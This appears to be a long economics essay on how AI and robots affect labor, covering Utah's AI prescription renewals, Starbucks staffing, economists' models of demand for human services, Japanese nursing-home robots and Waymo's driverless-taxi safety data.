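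At first the company's liability was also unclear. Doctronic told Nolan that it had a malpractice policy that would hold the AI to the same legal standard as a doctor. But its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Mello criticized the disclaimer in March, and in its May memo the state proposed deleting it and lifting the cap for renewals. Companies in the program must now carry insurance or set money aside, and they may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. According to Mello in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, courts haven't yet worked out who is liable when such a system injures someone, mostly because nobody has brought them such a case.

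For routine renewals, it is probably enough that someone can compensate harmed patients and a regulator can shut the system down. An insured company can compensate a patient at least as well as an individual doctor can, and losing permission to operate in a whole state is a stronger deterrent than a reprimand for one physician. A software correction reaches every patient at once, but so does an undetected error, which is the best reason to keep reviewing samples of the system's decisions. A company can't offer a person who feels responsible and can explain the decision face to face. That matters for a choice about ending treatment, but few patients get it today when a stranger renews their statin.

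But being able to pay is a hard condition to meet. If the average serious injury costs an insurer $500,000, the $4 fee would cover only one such injury per 125,000 renewals, even if the insurer received the whole fee. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 375,000 renewals without a serious injury to show that the rate is that low, and someone would have to notice any injuries and trace them to the AI. With 30,000 patients renewing four times a year, Utah would need about three years. Ten states of that size, pooling their data, would need less than four months.

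## Services that people want from a person

Making coffee requires no license and rarely leads to lawsuits, so if cafes still need people, either the machines aren't good enough or customers like being served by a person. Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks Starbucks shows that customers want people. In Imas's account, the company spent years automating its cafes and cutting staff, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas. It also brought back ceramic cups and had baristas write notes on the paper ones.

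Starbucks' own account is less clear-cut. In Starbucks' *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Brian Niccol said the company had been removing labor from its stores for a couple of years in the hope that equipment would make up for it, and that it hadn't. But most stores had reduced staff without getting the main new equipment. CBS News' *Starbucks' latest strategic pivot involves less automation, more baristas* reports that the Siren system, a set of machines for preparing drinks and food, was in fewer than 10 percent of the company's own US stores when Niccol paused it.

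Niccol also wanted the extra baristas to speed up service. A trial in 700 stores had convinced the company that more staff, used well, shortened waits and increased the number of purchases. Starbucks kept the technology that helped, including new coffee brewers and software that sets the order in which drinks are made. It also gave baristas an AI assistant that helps them fix equipment, according to Fortune (2026).

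The hiring was modest too. *Starbucks investments in coffeehouse partners are paying off* (Grams, 2026) reports that Starbucks has invested more than $500 million in staff since its turnaround began in late 2024. If all of that had paid for extra hours at $30 each, including benefits, each of the roughly 10,000 US stores that Starbucks runs itself would have gained about three hours of labor a day.

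Starbucks's sales at existing US stores were falling by 2 percent in early 2025 but rose by 7.7 percent in the July to September quarter of 2026, according to *Starbucks says US sales remain a bright spot* (Durbin, 2026). Starbucks had also closed hundreds of weaker stores, cut its menu by 30 percent and built up a billion-dollar matcha business, so it's hard to say how much the baristas contributed. The growth came from customers at all income levels, which suggests that a pleasant cafe appeals to many people, but Imas's larger argument depends on people wanting more human service as they get richer.

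### Why richer people might buy more human service

When machines make commodities cheaper, people can buy what they bought before and have money left over. Imas expects much of that money to go to relational services such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. If these services are also harder to automate, Baumol's cost disease raises their relative price and further increases their share of spending. Imas claims that relational work will remain a substantial part of rich economies, but not that labor's share of national income will hold up. Artists do only a small part of this work. "Starbucks workers are not performers," Imas told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*. They are ordinary people whom other people like dealing with.

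The main historical evidence comes from *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021). Spending can move between sectors because relative prices change or because people get richer and want different things. If demand for a service grows by 1.5 percent for every 1 percent of extra income, and the service starts at 20 percent of spending, doubling everyone's income at constant prices raises its share to 28 percent. Comin and colleagues estimated both effects with household data from the United States and India and postwar data from 39 countries. Income effects explained most of the shift between sectors within countries, and Imas puts their contribution at over 75 percent. In the model, these effects don't fade as people get richer.

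However, the study explains the move from farming to manufacturing to services, and services include banking and telecommunications as well as nursing. A family that gets richer and subscribes to a streaming service has moved its spending towards services without paying for contact with another person.

Household budgets provide more direct evidence. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and Imas reports much larger gaps for dining out, entertainment and education. Imas also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services. But most of that labor is needed because machines can't yet do the work. A restaurant needs a cook whether or not diners care who cooks their food. In banking, where a machine could do the job, richer and better-educated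 customers were among the first to stop visiting branches.

### What human-made art is worth

Imas thinks human work will keep its appeal partly because people want what others can't have. In an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't offering more to show off.

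Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether AI weakens this effect. People bid on art prints whose descriptions varied in how much AI had contributed. Bidders valued human-made art 44 percent more when the print was the only copy than when it was one of many. For AI-generated art, the increase was 21 percent. Imas concludes that people see anything AI makes as reproducible, however few copies exist.

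The result implies a fairly small price advantage for human-made prints. If both kinds of print were worth $100 when there were many copies, a single human-made copy would be worth $144 and a single AI-made copy $121, a difference of 19 percent. An AI print could easily be cheaper by more than that. Nursing also differs greatly from art prints, because a patient wants good care and doesn't need other patients to go without it.

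Other experiments suggest that people care less about human authorship when they have to spend time or money. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by either a human or an AI. Readers rated the story lower when it was labeled as AI-written, but they spent as much time on it and were willing to pay as much to finish it. In research described by Columbia Business School, people valued art labeled as human-made more highly only when they saw it next to art labeled as AI-generated. In a market where machines make most things, people might make that comparison constantly, or they might stop making it.

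### AI in relational jobs

Relational work might also stay human because AI can't learn it. Wong (2026) argues in *The Skill Content of AI* that AI learns from records of what people wrote and did, whereas a teacher who notices that a student has stopped listening draws on experience that no record contains. Wong therefore expects some tasks to stay human however cheap computing gets. One of Wong's examples is IKEA, whose chatbot was soon resolving about 47 percent of customer inquiries. The company retrained 8,500 call-center workers as remote interior design consultants, who brought in about €1.3 billion in revenue. This example shows that one company found valuable work for people whom a chatbot had partly replaced, but it is little evidence of what later systems could do.

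*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, and that it also out-persuaded debate champions. Persuasion is one of the ten items in Wong's index of relational work, so at least part of what the index measures doesn't require human experience.

A charity hires canvassers for the money they raise, and if software raises three times as much, the charity has little reason to keep them. Football fans, however, would not switch to watching robots because the robots passed better. Much of the work on Imas's list lies between these two cases. Parents want their children to learn to read, but they may also want them to be taught by an adult who knows and likes them. So many of the nearly 50 million Americans whom Imas counts in relational sectors have customers who might accept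 a machine that got better results.

### Trammell's objections

In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), the economist Philip Trammell accepts that some goods are "human-intrinsic," meaning that they count as the same good only if a human provides them. For example, a concert by robots is a different good from a concert by people, however well the robots play. But Trammell doubts that such goods will keep labor's share of income high.

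Limited time is one reason people may stop using human providers as machine-made goods improve. In Trammell's model, a person spends a fraction L of the day with human providers and the rest enjoying machine-made goods. The person's satisfaction is (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L, where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and N is their quality. Each unit of time spent with providers adds 1 unit of satisfaction but gives up N(1 − e^(−K)). Once N(1 − e^(−K)) is greater than 1, the person is best off spending no time with human providers, even if they're free. Some riders already prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber with a human driver, and Trammell expects that rich people with this preference wouldn't take the Uber even if it were free.

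This works well for entertainment but badly for some of the largest relational services. A nanny frees the parents' time instead of using it up, and a nursing-home resident may have too little company to fill the day.

Other things will stay scarce too, and they will compete with services from people for spending. The number of natural beaches is limited. In a lawsuit or a war, each side wants to outspend the other, so demand for machines that help it win may never run out. Neither these things nor performers dominate the economy today. Mining accounts for 1.2 percent of American GDP, and arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1 percent.

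Trammell's best argument is that people keep inventing things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all further income on singers. Singers still receive a tiny share of GDP, because cars, smartphones and other new goods were invented. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that the rich have probably always spent more on performers than the poor, yet societies have become hundreds of times richer without shifting their spending toward performers. Today's rich are therefore an unreliable guide to what everyone will buy when everyone is rich, because different goods will be available.

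Imas replies, correctly, that relational work is much broader than performance. Health care and education have grown, but they grew while machines couldn't do the work, so we can't infer from their growth what would happen if machines could. Hubmer's study supports Trammell on this point. Hubmer found that labor's share of American income fell even though richer people buy more labor-intensive things, because technology kept creating new uses for capital.

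### Bottleneck and supplementary work

All this concerns who gets the income. A service can employ millions of people without slowing the economy, and Imas welcomes the rising cost of human services because it keeps people in work.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to keep growing in amount or value if output is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay as it is. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include producing food and energy, advancing science and delivering goods. Hospitality, crafts and literature are probably supplementary, because people would miss them but having less of them wouldn't be a crisis.

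Restrepo then assumes that AI can do any job if it has enough computing power, controlling machines where the job is physical, and that computing power grows without limit. Machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, because otherwise ever more of everything else would pile up behind it. Some supplementary work may stay with people because automating it isn't worth the computing power. In simplified form, output becomes

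Y = A(Q + H) + N,

where Q is computing power, H is human work measured by the computing power it saves, A is output per unit of computing power, and N is what people produce in the work left to them. Because Q is added to human work instead of multiplied by it, a shortage of people no longer limits output. Growth approaches the growth rate of computing power, or a higher rate if AI also does research.

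Wages stay above zero but have a ceiling. If the computing power needed to replace an hour of a therapist's work costs $200, a therapist can't charge much more than that for long. Labor's share of income approaches zero because H stays roughly fixed while Q grows.

By Restrepo's numbers, this could take decades. The world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and a human brain is equivalent to between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains therefore have at least 80,000 times as much computing power as all the computers. Computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace computers would match human brains in 44 to 62 years. The current investment in AI chips could shorten that time considerably.

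Restrepo applies the same assumption to the human touch. A therapist's warmth may be impossible to copy exactly, but enough computing power could make up for it with a system that has perfect knowledge of the patient, never tires and is available at any hour. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that no amount of computing can replace an athlete, because the human struggle is part of what fans pay for. They add that this may not matter for growth, which can continue without automated sport if machines do enough tasks to keep output rising and the remaining tasks aren't essential.

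Their objection to how Restrepo combines tasks is more serious. Restrepo's formula for output covers both production and what consumers want, and it assumes that doubling every task doubles the result. But people's wants change as they get richer, as Lashkari found with Comin and Mestieri. People may have all the machine-made goods they want and still want more care or company. A service that is supplementary today could then become a bottleneck, and Restrepo acknowledges that the boundary between the two depends on future preferences.

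Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will keep growing so fast, and note that rare minerals could become bottlenecks. They cite a study of work that computer vision could already do. It found that in some cases employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### If machines can never do one of the tasks

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes one assumption and lets an essential physical task be impossible to automate at any cost. The same algebra applies to a service that people insist on getting from a person, since no machine could qualify. In the main version, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between machine work and human work is 1, so people always spend the same fraction β of their income on the human part. Labor's share of income then settles at β instead of zero, and the economy's growth rate is

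(1 − β) × growth of computing power + β × growth of human work,

where human work can grow through more workers or better productivity. If β is one half, computing power grows by 20 percent a year and human work doesn't grow at all, the economy still grows by 10 percent a year forever. With σ at 1, a permanent bottleneck covering half of all spending only halves the growth rate. With σ below 1, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which the human work improves.

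The paper also includes an example in which machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 years. The 80-year gap comes from assuming that physical tasks need ten million times as much computing power, which now grows by about 22 percent a year. The example has only about 500,000 full-time workers. With 150 million, both dates would be almost 30 years later, so they aren't much use as forecasts.

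### What GDP would record

Trammell has a simple model in which machines multiply freely while human services come to take most of people's spending. It consists of two equations:

Kₜ₊₁ − Kₜ = sAKₜ − δKₜ

Cₜ = u((1 − s)Kₜ, L)

K is the number of machines. A fraction s of them build more machines, and each of these can build A machines per period. The rest produce things for people to enjoy, alongside a fixed amount of human services, L. A fraction δ of all machines wears out each period. People aren't needed to build machines, so K can grow as fast as the machines can copy themselves.

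Trammell models people's satisfaction as u = 10(1 − e^(−M)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where M is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so the model doesn't assume an extreme preference for human services. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before. Because prices follow the value of one more unit, the price of machine-made goods eventually falls faster than their quantity rises, and the share of spending on human services approaches 100 percent.

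The table shows what happens if machine-made goods double every year while human services stay at 1. The last column gives growth calculated the way American statisticians calculate it for real GDP, by averaging the growth rates measured at the old and new years' prices.

| Year | Machine-made goods | Share of spending on human services | Measured growth in real consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9% | |
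| 1 | 2 | 12% | 85% |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 68% |
| 3 | 8 | 93% | 31% |
| 4 | 16 | over 99.9% | 3% |

Over the four years, machine-made goods increase sixteenfold and measured consumption about fourfold. After that, measured growth will be almost zero even if machines keep doubling. Counting new machines as investment wouldn't change this for long, because their price falls along with the price of what they make. If machines doubled every ten years instead, the same boom and slowdown would take forty years.

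In this case, the statistics would be accurate about consumers. By the third year, people already get more than 99.9 percent of the satisfaction that machine-made goods can give them, so more machines add almost nothing. But GDP would be a bad measure of what the machines could do if used for research or war, because it could stagnate while the economy's capacity for either doubled every year.

Nothing suggests that rich countries are close to this point. In the model, human services become about a thousand times more expensive relative to machine-made goods within three years. According to Wong, the prices of health care, education and personal services have risen only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than those of consumer goods since 1950. At the midpoint of that range, their relative price doubles in about 73 years.

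Trammell doesn't expect the economy to end up there either, because the model has a fixed list of goods. If people invented new goods fast enough to keep the value of one more unit at its year 0 level, the share of spending on human services would fall from 9 percent to 0.6 percent by year 4, and measured growth would stay close to the growth of machines. Trammell concludes that the desire for human services will probably slow the decline of labor's share but not reverse it. That seems right, given how reliably people have found new things to want, though invention would have to keep up with machines that multiply far faster than anything in the past.

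### How large the drag could be

The drag depends mostly on how much work people would insist on having a person do. Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinitely productive AI gives a rough range, assuming machines do everything else and the amount of human service stays the same. The result depends on σ and on the share of income that now pays for the human work.

Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are just under 0.6 percent of American GDP. At the other extreme, Imas counts nearly 50 million relational workers, almost a third of all American workers. If they earned average pay, they would receive about 20 percent of national income.

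| Work that stays human | Share of income | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 0.6% | 9 times | 167 times |
| All relational jobs | 20% | 2 times | 5 times |

The limit won't matter for decades if only performers and athletes stay human, but it will matter soon if people insist on a human for every relational job. A doubling of output over 30 years is growth of 2.3 percent a year, hardly different from the past. But relational jobs now employ only about a third of workers. If everyone else moved into them and did them equally well, there would be three times as much human service, and the figures in the bottom row would rise to roughly 6 and 15 times.

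Most relational jobs also include other work, so the bottom row is too pessimistic. Lichtenberg reports Imas's view that teachers' and doctors' jobs are now about half relational. If machines took over the other half, each teacher or doctor could spend twice as much time with people, which would double the supply of the part that customers want from a human. Caring jobs where the work is heavy and workers are scarce show most clearly how much machines can take over.

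## Robots in nursing homes

Caring for frail people requires both trust and physical presence, often at the same time. A nursing-home resident may need someone to lift them out of bed, notice that they have stopped eating, take responsibility if they fall and keep them company. Few countries other than Japan use care robots widely, so most of the good evidence is Japanese. The Japanese government has subsidized the development of care robots since 2013 and their purchase since 2015.

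### What the machines do

Japan defines care robots broadly enough to include a bed sensor that alerts staff when a resident gets up. The table shows the main types.

| Machine | What it does | What staff still do | Homes using it in 2017 | Homes using it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects that a resident has fallen or left the bed | Go to the room and help | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| Lifting aids | Support the carer's back or take the resident's weight | Position the resident and guide the move | 7.7% | 9.1% |
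| Mobility aids | Help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet | Supervise and prevent falls | 5.3% | |
| Companion robots | Talk to residents or respond to touch | Set the robot up and watch over its use | 2.8% | 1.0% |

The 2017 figures are from *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), and the 2025 figures are from *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026). Both sources used the same national survey, but the 2025 figures cover a wider range of facilities, so the comparison is rough.

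Even so, monitoring robots clearly spread fast, while lifting robots hardly spread at all, although the subsidies were meant to favour lifting. Japanese carers lift patients about 40 times a day, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (2026), and the government pays up to ¥1 million towards a lifting or bathing machine but only ¥300,000 towards most others. A bed sensor has the advantage of never touching anyone. Like the banking app, it also makes some trips unnecessary. In a government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32 percent of staff who had used monitoring robots said they visited residents' rooms less often.

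### What robots did to staffing

Nursing homes that buy robots are larger than those that don't, and they more often have a personnel manager and try to improve pay. If they also have more staff, the robots may not be the cause.

Eggleston and colleagues used the subsidies to get around this problem. Each of Japan's 47 prefectures planned how many robots it would subsidize, and in 2017 the plans ranged from none to more than one per nursing home. Homes didn't choose their prefecture's plan, and before the subsidies began, the prefectures that later offered them looked much like the others. If homes in generous prefectures had more staff, and the subsidies could affect staffing only through robots, then the robots caused the difference. Economists call a tool used this way, here the subsidy plans, an instrumental variable. One extra planned robot per home raised the chance that a home had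 any robots by 43 percentage points.

By this method, robots increased the number of care workers by 28 percent and the number of nurses by 39 percent. All the growth was in non-regular staff, who have flexible and often part-time contracts. Managers were also 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff, although turnover didn't fall by a statistically significant amount.

The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28 percent increase is about 12 people, but the typical subsidy in 2017 was at most ¥100,000 (about $1,000) per robot. Few managers would hire that many people because of a subsidized bed sensor. The study also compares homes with and without robots directly, adjusting for the same characteristics, and finds a difference of only 4 percent, which could be chance. Eggleston and colleagues suspect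 that this comparison understates the effect because homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots. That is plausible, but prefectures with generous subsidies may also have helped homes recruit in ways that the study couldn't fully control for.

The survey also counted people rather than hours, so replacing six full-time carers with twelve half-time ones would appear as a doubling of staff. The estimate for regular care workers is imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a 27 percent fall to a 17 percent rise. Eggleston and colleagues accept that total staff time may not have changed.

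The study is less encouraging about output per worker, which is what matters for economic growth. Revenue didn't rise measurably, because most homes were nearly full and the government sets their prices. Taken at face value, 26 percent more employees looking after the same number of residents means that output per employee fell by about a fifth. Shorter hours or better care could explain this, but the study doesn't show that robots eased the bottleneck.

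Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed nursing homes in 2020 and 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. According to a summary published by the Cato Institute, homes that adopted more robots, especially monitoring robots, used restraints less and had fewer cases of bedsores, and fewer of their employees quit. Mobility robots were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more by themselves. Doubling a home's monitoring robots was associated with 3 percent more care staff, or about 1.2 people. Homes with more monitoring and lifting robots also served more residents and earned more. The robots may have increased output, but growing homes may also just buy more equipment.

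### Why carers rejected the lifting robot

Surveys of managers can miss what happens when staff try to use robots. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese home with 80 residents and 37 care staff while it tried out three robots: Hug (which lifts people), Paro (a robotic seal) and Pepper (a humanoid that entertained residents). The care workers rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two, even though more than 80 percent of them had back pain. Wright recalls in AAGE's *Relatives and Robots* that they wanted to care with their own hands, and that one said Hug moved residents around "like a piece of luggage."

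The robots also created work for staff, who had to clean, store, update and move them. Wright concluded that they increased the number of tasks, made parts of the job less skilled and raised costs. At several other homes that had bought robots, staff and residents had largely stopped using them within a few months. The carers Wright studied were open to other technology. They used tablets to keep records, and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to clean the floors.

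These findings conflict with the statistics less than they seem to. More than half of the homes with robots in the 2017 sample had monitoring systems, whereas Wright observed a lifting machine and two companion robots, the types that have failed to spread. Neither Wright nor Eggleston and colleagues found that homes could manage with fewer staff. Eggleston and colleagues take the extra part-time staff as a sign that robots made the work easier, but some of those workers may have been doing the additional tasks that Wright describes. The improvement in retention favors the first explanation.

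Lifting robots also compete with sliding boards, which are very cheap and let a carer slide a person from bed to chair. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* cites a survey of 311 Japanese care facilities in which 52 percent used sliding boards and fewer than 3 percent used wearable lifting suits.

Cost alone doesn't explain the difference. Chiba Prefecture pays three quarters of the price of a machine, up to a limit. In its worked example, a bathing aid priced at ¥1.2 million costs the home ¥300,000, or about 310 hours of work at the average care worker's 2017 pay of ¥965 an hour. A machine that saved an hour a day would pay for itself in less than a year. If lifting aids at similar prices saved that much time, far more than 9 percent of homes would probably use them.

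### Care robots in 2026

A robot that lifted people without a carer's help would save much more time. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) report in *Into My Arms* that their robot AIREC moved a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair unaided, which they believe is a first for a humanoid. Japanese humanoids lifted people between 2006 and 2015, but a carer had to do part of the job, such as raising the legs.

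AIREC learned the task by trial and error in a simulation, which took about an hour on a single graphics card. Strength and safety are bigger problems. The mannequin weighed only 15 kilograms. To hold a 50-kilogram person, each shoulder motor would need about 375 newton meters of torque, but AIREC's are rated at 220. Stronger motors exist, so Miller and colleagues regard this as an engineering problem. In the demonstration, however, the robot replayed a recorded movement without adjusting it, and sometimes failed. A real patient might twist or have a spasm. The software can react to such movements in simulation, but nobody can guarantee it will always do so safely, and the robot would need touch sensors over its whole body. The wider research project aims to have a robot changing diapers by 2030, according to Phoenix.

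In other recent trials, the robots mostly avoid touching residents. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a wheeled humanoid carried dishes in a hospital in Nagoya. Seo (2026) describes a laundry robot whose developer wants it to take over work that doesn't require a care worker. Charm Care, which runs homes for older people, is investing ¥300 million in the robot maker Donut Robotics, and the two have been experimenting with humanoids since July, according to *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (APOC Wire, 2026). None of these trials has yet shown how much staff time the robots save.

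Robots wouldn't have to save much labor to matter. Japan had about 2.13 million care workers in 2024, and the Japanese health ministry (2026) expects it to need 2.72 million by 2040. To meet that need with the 2024 workforce, each worker would have to look after 28 percent more people, which requires productivity growth of only about 1.5 percent a year. Machines could achieve this by taking over 22 percent of the average shift. If carers spend that much time on laundry, meals, records and night rounds, robots could fill the whole gap without having to lift residents.

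### What residents and families accept

Older people have often been wary of care robots. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) cites German research in which older people assumed that a home with robots didn't have enough nurses. It also quotes a 2007 report in which the director of a Japanese home said that residents liked a talking robot for about a month and then lost interest. In a Hungarian survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, family carers welcomed robots that help people move or call for help, but were more hesitant about using robots for feeding and personal care. Nursing staff have similar preferences.

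Some people have good reasons to want a robot. Someone who needs a carer for every movement, for example, has to wait until one is free. Miller and colleagues quote Henry Evans, whom a stroke left mute and quadriplegic, as calling robots "the best hope for significant independence" for severely disabled people.

A lifting machine can also leave more time for human company. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* describes earlier research in a similar setting, which found that carers who used lifting equipment for a long time spoke to residents more often and that both groups smiled more.

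### How much care weighs in the economy

About 68 million people work in Japan, so care workers are roughly 3 percent of the workforce. If total employment didn't change, the 2.72 million needed in 2040 would be 4 percent. Long-term care insurance, which pays for most formal care, costs roughly 2 percent of GDP.

A bottleneck of this size would slow growth very little for a long time. If productivity in care never improved while productivity elsewhere rose by 2 percent a year, annual growth would at first be about 0.04 percentage points lower. If machines did everything else infinitely well and the amount of care stayed the same, output could still rise about fivefold with σ at 0.3, or fiftyfold with σ at 0.5, according to Jones and Tonetti's formula.

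Care's share of the economy could grow, because populations are aging and care is subject to the cost disease. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) reports that median pay in elder care in Germany rose by 62 percent between 2014 and 2024, compared with 43 percent in health and nursing care as a whole. The statistics also leave out unpaid care. The anthropologist Jason Danely, in his conversation with Wright for AAGE, says that families in Japan still meet most older people's care needs. Robots that let some of those relatives take paid jobs would add more to GDP than the size of the care sector suggests.

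In Japan, where the government fixes the price of care, scarcity shows up mainly as unfilled jobs. Mizokawa (2026) surveyed nursing homes in late 2025 and found that 64 percent were short of staff. Many have turned to foreign workers instead of robots. About 16 percent of homes in the 2017 sample employed foreign workers, compared with 65 percent in the 2025 survey. Immigration can relieve an embodiment bottleneck in one country only by drawing workers from another.

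### Which obstacle comes first

The first obstacle to tasks that involve touching residents is physical ability, including handling a moving person safely. Subsidies more than three times as large didn't make lifting aids common, so cost is probably not the main problem with today's machines. Cost may become a problem for humanoids, which have to do a lot of useful work to justify their price.

Staffing rules aren't yet the main limit either. Japan requires one care worker or nurse for every three residents, but ordinary nursing homes average one for every 1.2. By that count, each could look after 2.5 times as many residents before a home reached the legal limit, though the real margin is smaller because many staff work part-time. The health ministry has also begun to relax staffing requirements for some facilities that use technology. Rules about robots that lift people could be a greater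 obstacle, because a regulator would reasonably want proof of safety that developers can't yet give.

The wish for human company will probably last longest, but it applies to only part of the work. It contributed to the rejection of Hug, a machine that still needed a carer beside it. The carers were choosing between using the machine and lifting by hand. If a robot could work unattended, residents of an understaffed home would often be choosing between the robot and waiting for a carer, and many who dislike the idea of a robot might still prefer it to waiting.

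## Waymo's driverless taxis

Driving is easier to automate than nursing-home care because a taxi mostly has to avoid hitting people, while a care robot has to lift frail ones. It is also the first large physical job that AI does in public with no employee on board. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the biggest American operator of driverless taxis. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

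### The long wait for a working car

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose driverless car could finish a 142-mile desert course. None did, and the best car covered about 7 miles. A year later, five cars finished a similar course. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo. Forecasts soon became far too optimistic. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin suggested in 2012 that ordinary people would have self-driving cars within five years, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by 2020.

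In 2018, Waymo hoped to launch an autonomous taxi service in Phoenix by the end of the year, according to Automotive Fleet. Members of the public could take driverless rides there from 2020, but the cars covered only 74,000 driverless miles that year, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

Weekly rides then rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* calculated that Waymo could reach a million a week by early 2026 at that pace, but the next doubling took up to 19 months.

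Most of the delay before 2022 was technical. California gave Waymo permission to test without a driver in 2018, but Waymo's cars drove only 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022. If regulators had been the main obstacle, Waymo would probably have used its permission sooner. Distrust caused a shorter delay. California's utilities commission, which also regulates taxis, let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour from August 2023, the year after the service arrived there.

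Distrust did more damage to individual companies. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues say these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programs. Yet Waymo's 25-fold growth began five months before the Cruise crash and continued for a year and a half after it, so regulators and riders evidently distinguished between the two companies.

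### What still needs people

When a Waymo car can't make sense of a situation, it can contact a remote human agent for more information. Waymo credits this system with helping it expand safely, but its safety data don't include the number of agents. People also charge, clean and repair the cars. Waymo has to map a road before its cars can drive on it, according to Quartz (2026).

Crashes create more work with driverless taxis than with ordinary cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined 2,450 US crashes involving automated cars from all companies. In 791 of them a truck towed only the automated car, and in 159 it towed the other vehicle. The automated car was more often the one standing still when the crash happened, so damage doesn't explain the difference. A person can drive a dented car home, but if an automated car can't resume driving by itself, the company has to send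 someone to collect it.

The productivity gain from driverless taxis depends on how much human work each car still needs. Waymo has about 4,500 cars and provides half a million rides a week, or about 111 per car. If a human driver completes two rides an hour, each car replaces about 56 hours of driving a week. If each car needs 7 hours of cleaning, charging, repair and remote help a week, output per hour of labor is roughly eight times what it was with human drivers. If each car needs 14 hours, it is only about four times as high. Better driving software could reduce the remote help but not the time spent cleaning.

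### How safe the cars are

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. According to Waymo, they had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage data for the places where Waymo operates, and covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. Waymo raises the human injury rate because roughly 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to police, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

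Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They read the companies' reports on 977 incidents and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than adjusting the human figures. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The table compares injury crashes per million miles in the two analyses.

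| Area | Waymo's analysis: its cars | Waymo's analysis: humans | Reduction | Teoh and colleagues: Waymo cars | Teoh and colleagues: humans | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0.39 | 1.73 | 77% |

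The overall results agree closely, but partly by chance. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is five times as high as the one Teoh and colleagues use. Theirs covers the whole urban area but counts only crashes that police recorded, while Waymo's gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. The independent estimates are also imprecise because they rest on only 14 injury crashes.

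Empty cars make Waymo's safety record look somewhat better than it is. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes an injury. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo also had 82 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, so most of its safety advantage looks real.

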